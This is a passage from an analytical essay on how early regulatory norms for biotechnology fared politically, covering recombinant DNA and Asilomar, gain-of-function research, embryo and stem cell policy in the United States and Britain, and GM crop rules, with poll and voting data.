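The absence of accidents probably mattered more. One outbreak traced to a gene-splicing laboratory in 1977 could have revived Kennedy's bill. If the containment rules prevented such an outbreak, the early norm worked in that way too. But NIH removed most of the restrictions within six years and there were still no accidents, which suggests that ordinary experiments were never very dangerous. Researchers didn't always follow the rules, either. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene with a carrier that NIH hadn't yet approved, and had to destroy the clones and start again. They faced a hostile Senate hearing over it, but nobody was hurt.

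Commercial benefit came too late to explain why the bills failed, though it helps explain why nobody revived them. The company Genentech announced in September 1978 that it had made human insulin with the technique. Its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980, after Congress had lost interest. Before that, the prospect of profit had been an argument for regulation, because the NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies.

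Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to grow there. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) gives the example of Biogen, which chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the city's rules were clear and consistent. On Pierson's account of policy feedback, an industry that benefits from a rule is likely to defend it.

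Low visibility can't explain the early years, when the guidelines made the front pages and reporters crowded into Cambridge City Hall. It fits the decades since 1980 much better, because politicians had little to gain from reopening a question about laboratory procedure that most voters had forgotten.

Party competition is another explanation, and it may be the best one for 1977. Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted stricter control, Harvard and many biologists opposed it, and both sides had Democratic allies. Any Democratic leader who made gene splicing a party cause would have split the party's supporters, and Republicans had no obvious reason to take it up. Recombinant DNA fits the window hypothesis, but it would probably have stayed out of party politics even if the norm had been weaker or come later.

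### Who set the agenda

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from Asilomar. In Hurlbut's view, the scientists kept control of the decision by defining the problem as germs escaping from laboratories, a subject on which they were the obvious experts. Citizens could react to the scientists' agenda but had no part in setting it. Hurlbut also objects to later scientists using the memory of Asilomar to claim the same authority over other technologies.

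The record supports much of this. Grace notes that the organizers deliberately left out the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists that weighing the risks of their work against its benefits was a decision for society. Scientists who disagreed could also find it hard to speak up. In 1977 The Harvard Crimson quoted Ursula Goodenough, a biologist who had dropped out of the Cambridge dispute because she and others felt "very pressured."

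Berg answered that genetic engineering of people was a distant prospect in 1975, and that the meeting had to decide whether ordinary experiments could start again. A wider agenda might well have produced no agreement. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) defends the scientists more broadly, crediting them with four decades of successful self-regulation and an unusual willingness to talk to other disciplines, journalists and the public. Baltimore has said that things would have been much worse without Asilomar.

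Both sides can be right, because much of the public involvement came after Asilomar. Cambridge gave residents a say despite the objections of many Harvard scientists, and the government put lay members on the NIH committee more than three years after the conference. The norm that lasted therefore differed somewhat from the one the scientists had agreed among themselves. This is an argument for bringing outsiders in early when copying Asilomar, even though they make agreement slower.

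The recombinant DNA norms left out human genetic engineering, but that didn't make the issue partisan when it returned. In 2019, after a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies, two Democratic senators and a Republican jointly called for international guidelines, Akst reported in *US Senators Call for International Guidelines for Germline Editing*.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

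Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In the controversial kind, researchers make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. This work often uses recombinant DNA, so the NIH guidelines cover much of it, but its political history has been very different from that of recombinant DNA research in general.

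In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu scientists agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments, much as Berg's group had done in 1974, and the pause lasted about a year. The Obama administration suspended federal funding for some of the work in 2014. The first Trump administration lifted the suspension in December 2017 and instead required a special review of the riskiest proposals. The parties had not yet taken clear positions, so these were early norms by the definition used here.

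Covid-19 changed that. NIH had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic began. Senator Rand Paul and other Republicans accused Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, of funding gain-of-function research there and lying about it. Fauci denied both charges. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House panel concluded that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory, and the panel's Democrats issued a separate report that rejected the majority's accusations against Fauci. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from.

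The parties still agreed on some points. In May 2021 the Senate accepted by voice vote an amendment from Paul to bar federal money for gain-of-function research in China. The parties disagreed much more about whether American scientists and officials were to blame for the pandemic.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and required agencies to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The order also called for replacing a stricter Biden administration oversight policy that was due to take effect the next day. NIH asked researchers to identify affected projects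 by the end of June and later suspended dozens of them, including studies of tuberculosis. The White House missed the 120-day deadline it had set for the replacement policy.

Trump imposed a suspension in his second term, although his first administration had lifted an earlier one. Neither party's position followed from a long-held view about virology. Republicans took up the issue when it became part of a larger fight over China, Fauci and the government's response to the pandemic, which fits the party competition account of how issues become partisan.

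The oversight system also differed from the one for recombinant DNA. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met in public and NIH published its transcripts, while federal officials reviewed only a handful of the riskiest pathogen experiments, and did so in private. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* draws the lesson that secrecy and late public involvement are dangerous. More openness might have protected the researchers' reputation somewhat, but it is hard to believe that any committee procedure could have kept the subject out of politics once people suspected, even without proof, that an accident had caused a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans.

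The older norm has survived this dispute so far, and NIH's draft replacement for the guidelines would keep their local committees. Republican support for school vaccine requirements, by contrast, fell after the pandemic. One possible reason for the difference is that the guidelines apply to laboratories and don't require parents to do anything.

### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organizers tried to correct the narrowness of the original by inviting students, social scientists, artists and policymakers as well as biologists. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that they also added biological weapons to the program, a topic the 1975 organizers had excluded.

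Mirror life was among the subjects. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one version of each. *Mirror life at the crossroads* defines a mirror organism as one made entirely of the opposite versions. Nobody has created one. Scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognize mirror bacteria and that natural predators couldn't digest them, so the bacteria might spread unchecked.

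MIT Media Lab's *On Trust* lists an agreement not to pursue mirror life among the results that participants discussed. The first meeting had ended with a single set of rules, but at this one groups wrote separate statements, which they called "entreaties," and published those that at least 10% of participants endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Ten percent is a low bar, and no funding agency backs the entreaties. The Asilomar statement became a norm with real force only when NIH made it a condition of its grants.

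Not all scientists want a ban. At two later meetings in Japan, participants agreed that safety mattered but favored rules based on evidence and developed through open discussion with the public. If governments prohibit mirror organisms soon, they will be acting earlier than Berg did, before the technology exists and before either party has noticed it. Such a ban would be easy to maintain at first, since hardly anyone has a reason to break it. It would be harder to maintain if companies that make mirror-image molecules for medicines found that mirror cells were the cheapest way to produce them.

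## Embryo and stem cell research in the United States and Britain

Embryo research is a harder test of early norms than recombinant DNA, because many of its opponents believe that it kills human beings. Advisers to the American and British governments began with the same rule, that scientists should not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Embryo research later divided the parties in the United States but mostly did not in Britain.

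About five days after fertilization, a human embryo is a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells, and some of the cells inside can still become any tissue of the body. Researchers can move these cells into a dish, where they divide almost indefinitely. The descendants of one embryo's cells are called a stem cell line. A team led by James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin made the first human lines in 1998, and most lines since then have come from embryos left over at fertility clinics.

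Making an embryonic stem cell line destroys the embryo, but laboratories can then use the line for decades without destroying another embryo. American policy has depended on the difference between making lines and using them.

### Where the 14 days came from

In July 1978 an English woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. The next year the Ethics Advisory Board of the US health department concluded that research on IVF embryos was acceptable only if the donors consented and the research stopped by the 14th day, when an embryo would normally have finished implanting in the womb.

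The British government set up its own committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's 1984 report recommended the same limit for a different reason. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body's axis will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is harder to argue that it is already one particular person.

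Warnock admitted the exact number of days was somewhat arbitrary. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she wanted a clear limit because "everyone can count up to 14." The rule was a compromise that left the moral question open. It offered almost nothing to people who believe life begins at conception, and three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

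For decades the rule also barely restricted scientists, because for most of that time nobody could keep embryos alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). The philosopher Anna Smajdor, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, suggests that the rule may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept.

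The rule began to restrict research in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments. Within five years the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, had removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The society now wants each country to hold a public discussion before allowing such research. The rule's first thirty years are weak evidence that early norms last, because it was not yet restricting research. The decade since 2016 is better evidence. Many scientists have asked for a longer limit during that time but have continued to observe the existing one.

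### Federal money and the Dickey-Wicker amendment

The American board also concluded that the government could consider paying for embryo research. Federal rules required the board to review any such project, but its mandate ran out in 1980 and no administration appointed a new board. The government therefore funded no IVF research for more than a decade, although Congress had never voted for a ban. Private clinics operated with few restrictions.

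In 1993, Congress removed the requirement for the board's review. A panel of NIH advisers then recommended funding some embryo research, including a few studies on embryos created for the purpose. President Bill Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research. Republicans had just won control of Congress, and two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, wrote a broader ban into the health department's budget for 1996. The Dickey-Wicker amendment prohibits the department from paying for research that creates, destroys or endangers human embryos.

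The amendment covers only one year's spending, so Congress has to keep renewing it. It has always done so, even in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. This is some evidence against the window hypothesis, because Dickey-Wicker came from one side of the abortion dispute and has still lasted about thirty years. Removing it would require a fight over a large budget bill that Congress has to pass, and supporters of stem cell research have found a way to work within it.

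In 1999 the health department's lawyers concluded that stem cells are not embryos. On their reading of the law, the government could not pay scientists to create a stem cell line but could pay them to study one that somebody else had created with private money. NIH issued guidelines on this basis in 2000, but President Bush took office before NIH had funded any of the work.

### The Bush compromise

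Bush announced a narrower policy on August 9, 2001. The government would fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on any made afterwards. Bush reasoned that the embryos used to make the existing lines were already dead, so paying for this research would not encourage anyone to destroy more.

The policy was popular at first. Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research* reported that 60% of Americans approved of it and 34% disapproved. Among Democrats, 42% approved. Of all Americans who disapproved, 56% thought the limits were not strict enough and 36% thought they were too strict.

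The compromise funded research only on stem cell lines that existed by a set date, so it became more restrictive as science advanced. The administration had counted more than 60 existing lines, but only about 20 turned out to be available and usable, and scientists soon wanted newer ones. In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to fund research on new lines from embryos left over at fertility clinics, with 50 Republicans in favor. The Senate passed the bill the next year by 63 votes to 37. Bush vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill in 2007.

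### When voters divided

Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, review earlier studies of surveys from 2001, 2002 and 2003. In those years, religion had the strongest effect on support for funding, and party identity had no statistically significant effect once researchers controlled for religion and other factors. After the 2004 election, party had a substantial effect of its own.

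In May 2003, Gallup's *Medicine Meets Morality in Stem Cell Debate* found that roughly half of each party thought embryonic stem cell research was morally acceptable. Opinion differed far more by church attendance and by views on abortion. The research was acceptable to 38% of weekly churchgoers and 67% of those who seldom went, and to 38% of people who called themselves pro-life and 71% of those who called themselves pro-choice.

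Two years later the parties were far apart. Gallup's *Americans OK With Using Embryos in Medical Research* (2005) put the shares at 72% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Gallup published no exact party figures for 2003, but 54% of all adults found the research acceptable that year, and the parties were close together. Using that number for both gives a rough estimate of the change:

*2003: 54 − 54 = 0 points*
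*2005: 72 − 47 = 25 points*
*Democrats rose by about 18 points, and Republicans fell by about 7.*

Each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, perhaps a third of them in each party, so the margin of error on a party gap is around 8 points, too small to explain the change. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the gap appeared because support for the research rose among Democrats, while support among Republicans fell by much less.

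Other questions had divided the parties earlier. The table includes figures from Gallup's August 2001 polls and McMurray's *Stem Cells Divide Republicans and Democrats* (2004).

| Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2001 | Fund research on embryos created for research | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| Early August 2001 | Fund research on embryos made by cloning | 29% | 20% | 9 points |
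| Mid-August 2001 | Approve of Bush's decision | 42% | 79% | 37 points |
| May 2003 | Research is morally acceptable | About half | About half | Small |
| October 2004 | Ease or lift the limits on funding | 76% | 37% | 39 points |
| May 2005 | Ease or lift the limits on funding | About 60% | 36% | About 24 points |
| May 2005 | Research is morally acceptable | 72% | 47% | 25 points |

The gaps in 2001 are consistent with the finding that party had no effect of its own. Republicans were more religious on average, which would have produced a difference even if nobody was following a party. The 37-point gap on Bush's decision is a special case because the question named a president, and many people answer such questions out of loyalty. Still, the parties' supporters disagreed somewhat from the start.

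### The 2004 campaign

In 2001 Republican leaders disagreed publicly about embryonic stem cell research. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who opposed abortion, supported the research, as did Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease. Republican voters therefore heard no single message from their party.

The message became much clearer during the 2004 campaign. Democratic strategists saw stem cells as a wedge issue, one that could win over some Republican voters. Senator John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to lift Bush's restrictions, and President Reagan's son Ron spoke in favor of the research at the Democratic convention. Nisbet and Markowitz cite a survey of 425 registered voters who were interviewed in September and again after a debate in October. The share who knew that Kerry supported funding rose from 43% to 68%, and the share who knew that Bush opposed it rose from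 58% to 68%.

Far fewer people learned the details. Even among those interested in the debate, only a small proportion knew that scientists had used adult stem cells for years, or how few embryonic lines qualified for federal money. This fits party cue theory, since voters only need to know where the candidates stand to follow one of them.

Democrats had a reason to press the issue. McMurray reported in October 2004 that 53% of Americans thought Kerry would handle stem cell research better, against 33% for Bush. Pressing it doesn't seem to have changed many Republicans' minds, though, as 37% of them wanted looser limits on the research that October and 36% did the next May. Over the same months, support for looser limits among Democrats fell from 76% to about 60%. Sampling error may account for some of that drop, but Democrats may also have cared less about the subject once Kerry stopped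 talking about it.

Both parties campaigned on stem cells again in 2006 and 2008, and news coverage declined only after President Obama expanded funding in 2009. The party gap outlasted the coverage, as the gap on race did in the 1970s.

### Beliefs about science

According to Nisbet and Markowitz, party was never the main thing that divided Americans over stem cells. They combined eight national surveys of about 8,000 people in total, taken between 2002 and 2010. The surveys measured support for medical research using stem cells from human embryos, optimism about science, and reservations about science, such as the view that research pays too little attention to society's moral values.

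Once the researchers had accounted for religion, ideology, views on abortion and other characteristics, adding party barely improved the prediction, raising a standard measure of fit from 0.327 to 0.333. Adding the beliefs about science raised it to 0.387. The difference in support between people with the strongest reservations and people with none was about three times the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

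Seventy-four percent of optimists, who scored high on optimism and low on reservations, favored the research, compared with 39% of pessimists, who scored the opposite way. The pessimists included nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The two groups were 27 points apart in 2002 and again in 2010, although support rose in both groups.

These results may overstate the role of beliefs about science. Someone who disliked embryo research could have had it in mind when agreeing that science neglects moral values, so the belief may partly result from the opinion it was meant to explain. Party can also influence people through their ideology and views on abortion, so controlling for these may have hidden some of its effect. Comparing people at opposite ends of a scale also makes the differences look larger than they are for most people, who are somewhere in the middle.

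The surveys also show that college-educated Democrats and Republicans were already far apart in 2002, while people without degrees began to divide by party only after the 2004 election. Zaller's theory predicts this order if educated people follow politics more closely. A poll of the whole public can therefore show little party division even after the most attentive voters have taken sides. For a new technology, a small party gap among people who follow politics closely would be more reassuring than a small gap overall.

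### What the fight left alone

American politicians fought over federal money. Most of the rules about how scientists should treat donors and embryos stayed out of the fight.

| Rule | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Federal funding for research on newer stem cell lines | Bush refused it in 2001, Obama allowed it in 2009, and NIH stopped approving new lines in 2026 |
| Federal funding for research on fetal tissue | Trump restricted it in 2019, Biden restored it in 2021, and NIH ended it for tissue from elective abortions in 2026 |
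| No federal money for destroying embryos | In force since 1996 under presidents of both parties |
| Donors must consent, and nobody may pay them for embryos | In the funding rules of Clinton, Bush and Obama |
| 14-day limit | In professional guidelines and some state laws, with scientists asking for more time |

The consent rules are the clearest case of a norm that survived. Bush's policy reversed much of Clinton's, and Obama's reversed Bush's, but all three required that the embryos be left over from fertility treatment and that the donors had agreed without payment. Neither side had much reason to attack these rules, because people who think the research amounts to killing don't object to asking donors for permission, and scientists benefit when they can show that donors were willing.

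Oversight committees grew out of the fight over funding. Bush's limits applied only to federal money, so states and private donors paid for work on newer lines. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, with the support of their Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger. Much of this work had no federal rules, and in 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published voluntary guidelines. The Academies recommended that institutions keep to the 14-day limit and set up committees of scientists, ethicists and members of the public to review proposals. Many universities followed the guidelines. NIH never made the committees compulsory, so their role now varies from place to place.

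The 2005 guidelines were not an early norm by the definition used here, because the parties had already divided, but they spread anyway. This suggests that professionals can agree on rules during a partisan fight if the rules don't decide the question the parties are fighting about. It also suggests that something other than early timing protected the older consent rules.

### The decisions of 2026

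Researchers sometimes use tissue from aborted fetuses to study infections and early development. In June 2019, Trump's first administration stopped NIH's own scientists from using this tissue, and its policies led to the rejection of most outside funding requests, according to Powers Health's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). Biden reversed these restrictions in 2021. On January 22, 2026, NIH ended all its funding for research on tissue from elective abortions (NIH, 2026).

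The next day NIH stopped reviewing new entries to its registry of embryonic stem cell lines, which lists the lines scientists can study with NIH money. The 503 lines already on the registry remain eligible. More than 200 of them carry mutations associated with diseases, according to NIH's notice to researchers. NIH took comments until April 24 on where other methods could replace embryonic cells. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

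NIH defended both steps mainly on scientific grounds. It had funded only 77 projects using fetal tissue in fiscal year 2024 and had approved no new stem cell line since December 2023. Scientists can now turn ordinary adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones and don't require an embryo. NIH's spending on induced cells has been rising, while its spending on embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019.

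The ISSCR replied that newer methods can't yet answer some questions that scientists study with fetal tissue, and that the work had long had bipartisan support. It also asked NIH to lift the pause on new stem cell lines. In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group that opposes abortion, welcomed the review of embryonic stem cell funding.

Better substitutes probably made the decisions easier, but they don't explain the timing. Fetal tissue policy has changed with the president's party three times in seven years, and no reversal in the science accounts for the 2021 change. Trump's first administration left Obama's policy on embryonic stem cells in place, but his second has gone further.

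In 2026 the parties were still at least 24 points apart on the morality of embryonic stem cell research, although scientists had first made human induced cells, which can replace embryonic cells in some research, in 2007. Gallup found that overall acceptance rose from 52% in 2002 to 66% in 2020 and has since slipped to 59%. Substitutes for CFCs removed a reason to fight over the ozone layer, but once people associate a subject with abortion, making the original research less necessary may do little to bring the parties together.

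### Britain's licensing law

Britain's 14-day limit came close to failing. In February 1985, seven months after the Warnock report, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research altogether. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who was by then an Ulster Unionist MP, sponsored it. The bill ran out of time before becoming law.

During the delay, the Medical Research Council, which funds much of Britain's medical research, and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority that inspected laboratories and enforced the Warnock limit. Researchers and patients started a campaign group, Progress, to explain the work to politicians. When the government introduced a bill based on the Warnock report, it let members of Parliament choose between a clause that allowed research and one that banned it. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow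 research.

These were free votes, in which party leaders let members follow their consciences. In most other votes, leaders tell members how to vote and can punish those who disobey. Members also voted on abortion as part of the same bill, setting a limit of 24 weeks for most cases, and that didn't become a contest between the parties either.

The resulting law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a license. A new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), issues the licenses and inspects the clinics and laboratories. At least half its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, which gives it some independence from the people it regulates. Under the act, the HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed.

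Parliament later showed twice that it could expand research without reopening the whole law. The 1990 act allowed research for only a few purposes, mostly related to fertility and inherited disease, so it didn't clearly allow scientists to make stem cells for treating conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In December 2000 the Commons voted 366 to 174 to add research on serious diseases to the permitted purposes, and the change took effect the next month. Britain was therefore licensing the creation of new stem cell lines while Bush was refusing to fund research on them.

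The 2008 dispute was more heated. The government wanted to allow embryos that combined human and animal material, for example by putting the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg. Prime Minister Gordon Brown at first expected Labour members to support the bill, but allowed free votes on its most disputed parts after Catholic bishops and some Catholic ministers objected. The Commons rejected a ban on the hybrid embryos by 336 votes to 176. It also rejected several attempts to lower the time limit for abortion and kept the 14-day limit.

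Free votes don't remove party differences. Labour politicians have usually been more permissive than Conservatives on such questions, so Britain had a party gap too. But neither party's leadership made opposition to embryo research part of what the party stood for. David Cameron, the Conservative leader in 2008, supported research on hybrid embryos.

### From 14 days to 28 or 30

The 2016 experiments reopened debate over the limit. The HFEA's chief executive announced at a conference held by the fertility charity PET that the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in medicine, recommended a maximum of 30 days.

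Thirty days would let scientists watch the neural tube close. The tube develops into the brain and spinal cord, and its failure to close properly causes serious birth defects. Under the council's proposal, scientists who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a particular limit for each project, and the HFEA would write that limit into the license. The council also consulted members of the public, including 110 people at a citizens' summit.

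Smajdor objects that the scientists who told the public about the likely benefits are the ones who want to do the research. In comments quoted by the Science Media Centre, she argues that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated but helped shape opinion at the time. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London, welcomes the longer limit because much about development between days 14 and 30 is still unknown.

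No British scientist can legally cross the limit until Parliament changes the law, and advisers have spent years debating whether it should. That counts against any claim that the limit gave way as soon as it hindered research. The limit is the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. As with recombinant DNA, the system of review looks more durable than the restrictions it began with, which will do little to reassure people who regard the limit as a moral boundary.

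### Why Britain was different

Timing alone can't explain the difference, because the American board proposed the 14-day limit five years before Warnock did. Britain backed the limit with a law and a regulator. The American board had no successor, and its limit survived in guidelines that no national body was responsible for enforcing. This supports the argument that early norms need staff, budgets and legal force to last.

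Abortion politics probably explain much of why Britain managed to build that system. Parliament legalized most abortions in Britain in 1967, in a free vote on a bill introduced by an individual member, and the main parties have treated abortion as a matter of conscience ever since. In the United States, the Republican Party's 1980 platform called for a constitutional amendment to protect unborn children, just as the ethics board was disappearing. A Republican president who revived the board would have angered some of the party's most committed activists.

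The 1985 vote supports the same conclusion. Most members who voted wanted to ban the research, and no law or regulator existed yet, but the parties still didn't take opposite sides. Britain avoided a partisan split before its early norm had any legal force, so that legal force can't have been the cause.

In 1990 Germany banned research that destroys embryos, and in 2002 it allowed scientists to import stem cells only if the lines had existed before January 1 of that year. This cutoff was much like Bush's compromise and became outdated in the same way. In 2008 the German parliament moved it to May 2007 in a vote that crossed party lines. Nisbet and Markowitz note that Germany's rules are stricter than America's even though its political culture is more secular and liberal, and that memories of Nazi medicine make Germans wary of the research. Evidently, an early norm can avoid a party fight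 whether it is strict or permissive, if the parties aren't already organized around the moral question behind it.

The two countries' constitutions also matter. An American president can change what NIH pays for without a vote in Congress, so one election can reverse the policy. A British government that wanted to ban embryo research would have to get a bill through Parliament. Even if British parties had been as divided as American ones, Britain's rules would probably have changed less often than America's.

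The 1990 act kept Britain's rules stable and gave politicians a regulator they could trust with difficult cases. But the absence of a party fight over abortion better explains why no main party opposed those rules. Abortion could still become a party issue. In 2025 Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, called the 24-week abortion limit "ludicrous." If a bill to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research reaches Parliament, party leaders will again have to decide whether to allow a free vote.

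## Genetically modified crops: public dispute without a party divide

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, usually so that it resists insects or survives a weedkiller. American farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996, ten years after the federal government settled its rules for them. Many Americans distrust the food, but Democrats and Republicans distrust it about equally. Two comparisons cast doubt on whether the early rules prevented a party divide. Europe also wrote rules early and had a furious public dispute. The United States adopted rules for meat grown from animal cells that were much like those for GM crops, and politicians divided over the meat within a year of its going on sale.

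### Judging the product

The NIH guidelines covered laboratory research, but by the mid-1980s companies wanted to grow engineered plants outdoors and sell them. President Reagan approved the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* in June 1986. The announcement (Reagan Library, 1986) predicted that biotechnology would become a major industry and described the promise of crops that could resist frost or make their own fertilizer.

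The framework relied on existing laws. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, officials assumed that genetic engineering posed no special risk in itself, so agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made. For corn with an added gene that makes it poisonous to caterpillars, the Department of Agriculture checks whether the plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates the poison as a pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the corn as food. Companies usually consult the FDA before selling a new GM food, but the law doesn't require it.

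The 1986 framework was an early norm, because the parties had no distinct positions on GM crops at the time. Officials of one administration wrote it and Congress never voted on it, so it was not a bipartisan agreement. It required fairly little of the companies it covered, which makes its survival a weak test of early norms. President Obama's White House updated the framework three decades later and kept its reliance on existing laws. By then farmers and seed companies had a strong reason to defend it, since GM varieties had made up more than half of American soybeans as early as 2000.

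### Distrust in both parties

The framework did not persuade the public that genetically modified food was safe. In a pair of 2014 surveys, Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults thought it was safe, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That 51-point gap was the largest of the 13 that the surveys measured between scientists and the public.

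Political differences were tiny by comparison. The table gives Pew's figures and a 2006 General Social Survey result, which Discover's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* breaks down by ideology instead of party.

| Year | Opinion | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Will not eat GM food | 30% of liberals | 31% of conservatives |
| 2014 | Food grown with pesticides is safe | 23% of Democrats | 39% of Republicans |
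| 2016 | GM food is worse for health | 40% of Democrats | 39% of Republicans |
| 2016 | Organic produce is healthier | 60% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |

In 2014 Pew Research Center found no statistically significant party gap on the safety of GM food, though 47% of men and only 28% of women thought it was safe. In the same survey, Republicans and Democrats differed by 16 points over pesticides. So Americans could disagree about food along party lines, but they didn't over GM food, even though farmers use weedkillers on many GM crops. Pesticides may have reminded people of the older argument over environmental regulation, while GM food did not.

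The share of adults who thought GM food was worse for health then rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, according to Pew Research Center. The Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020) gives a figure of 51% for October 2019. In surveys from March 2022 to November 2025, 40% of people who received federal food assistance agreed that GM food was safe, compared with 35% of everyone else (Balagtas and Bryant, 2025, *Consumer Food Insights*). These results aren't broken down by party, so they can't show whether the gap between parties has stayed small.

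### The labeling law

Elected officials divided by party more than their voters did. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from requiring labels on GM food and left national labeling voluntary. The bill passed 275 to 150, with only 45 Democrats in favor. A similar bill failed in the Senate the next March. Vermont had passed its own law requiring companies to print "produced with genetic engineering" on the package from July 2016.

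Food companies wanted to avoid having a different label for each state, which gave both sides a reason to bargain. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the compromise, according to Vegetable Growers News' *House passes GMO labeling bill* (2016). It required disclosure nationwide and overrode Vermont's law. Companies could choose between a sentence, a symbol, and a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

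The bill cleared a procedural vote in the Senate by 65 to 32 and passed by 63 to 30 on July 7, 2016. Biofortified's *Senate passes GMO labeling compromise bill* (2016) counted 41 Republicans and 22 Democrats in favor, about three quarters of the Senate's Republicans and half of its Democrats. The House approved it a week later by 306 to 117. Republicans held 247 seats, so at least 59 Democrats voted for it. Vermont's delegation, including Senator Bernie Sanders, objected most loudly because they thought the measure fell short of their state's law, according to PBS's *Congress approves bill requiring first GMO food labels*.

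The parties still differed by about 25 points in the Senate, but that gap was far smaller than the one in the House a year earlier. The compromise also departed in part from the 1986 framework, because a "bioengineered" label singles out a food for how it was made, which was not supposed to matter under the framework. It left the framework unchanged for safety review, which the public follows less closely.

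### Why no party took it up

GM food has critics on the left who object to corporate control of seeds and critics on the right who distrust federal agencies, and many people across the political spectrum find the idea disgusting. The psychological study *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* found that belief in free markets, which strongly predicts climate skepticism, did not predict views of GM food. People who believed in conspiracy theories were somewhat more likely to reject the technology. The framework can't be the reason distrust was spread so evenly, because hardly any voters had heard of it.

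Both parties had senators from farm states that grew GM corn and soybeans, and these senators ran the agriculture committees. The framework contributed to this shared interest by letting farmers adopt the crops before opponents could organize a public campaign. By the time shoppers were asking for labels, a ban would have hurt growers in Democratic Minnesota as well as Republican Kansas.

In 2016, only 16% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they cared a great deal about GM food. The economist Jayson Lusk and two colleagues compared surveys from 2011 and 2018 and found that the parties' voters had moved closer together on organic and local food. In Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020), Lusk suggests that the media and politicians pay so little attention to food policy that people "don't know how to answer according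 to their political intuitions." Food technology was a partial exception, since Democrats had moved further than Republicans toward wanting government control.

The framework probably helped keep attention low. Agencies approved each crop under existing laws, so members of Congress almost never had to vote on one, much as health boards spared legislators a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine. But the framework probably mattered less than the fact that distrust was spread evenly across the parties, which would have made GM food a poor cause for either party under almost any rules.

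### Europe judges the process

The European Community chose the opposite principle in 1990. Its directive required authorization before anyone could release a genetically modified organism, whatever its new trait. The directive covered a weedkiller-resistant plant if a laboratory had produced the trait by inserting a gene, but not if a breeder had produced it by ordinary crossing. This rule was also early, since no GM crop was on sale in Europe, and it was much more cautious than the American one.

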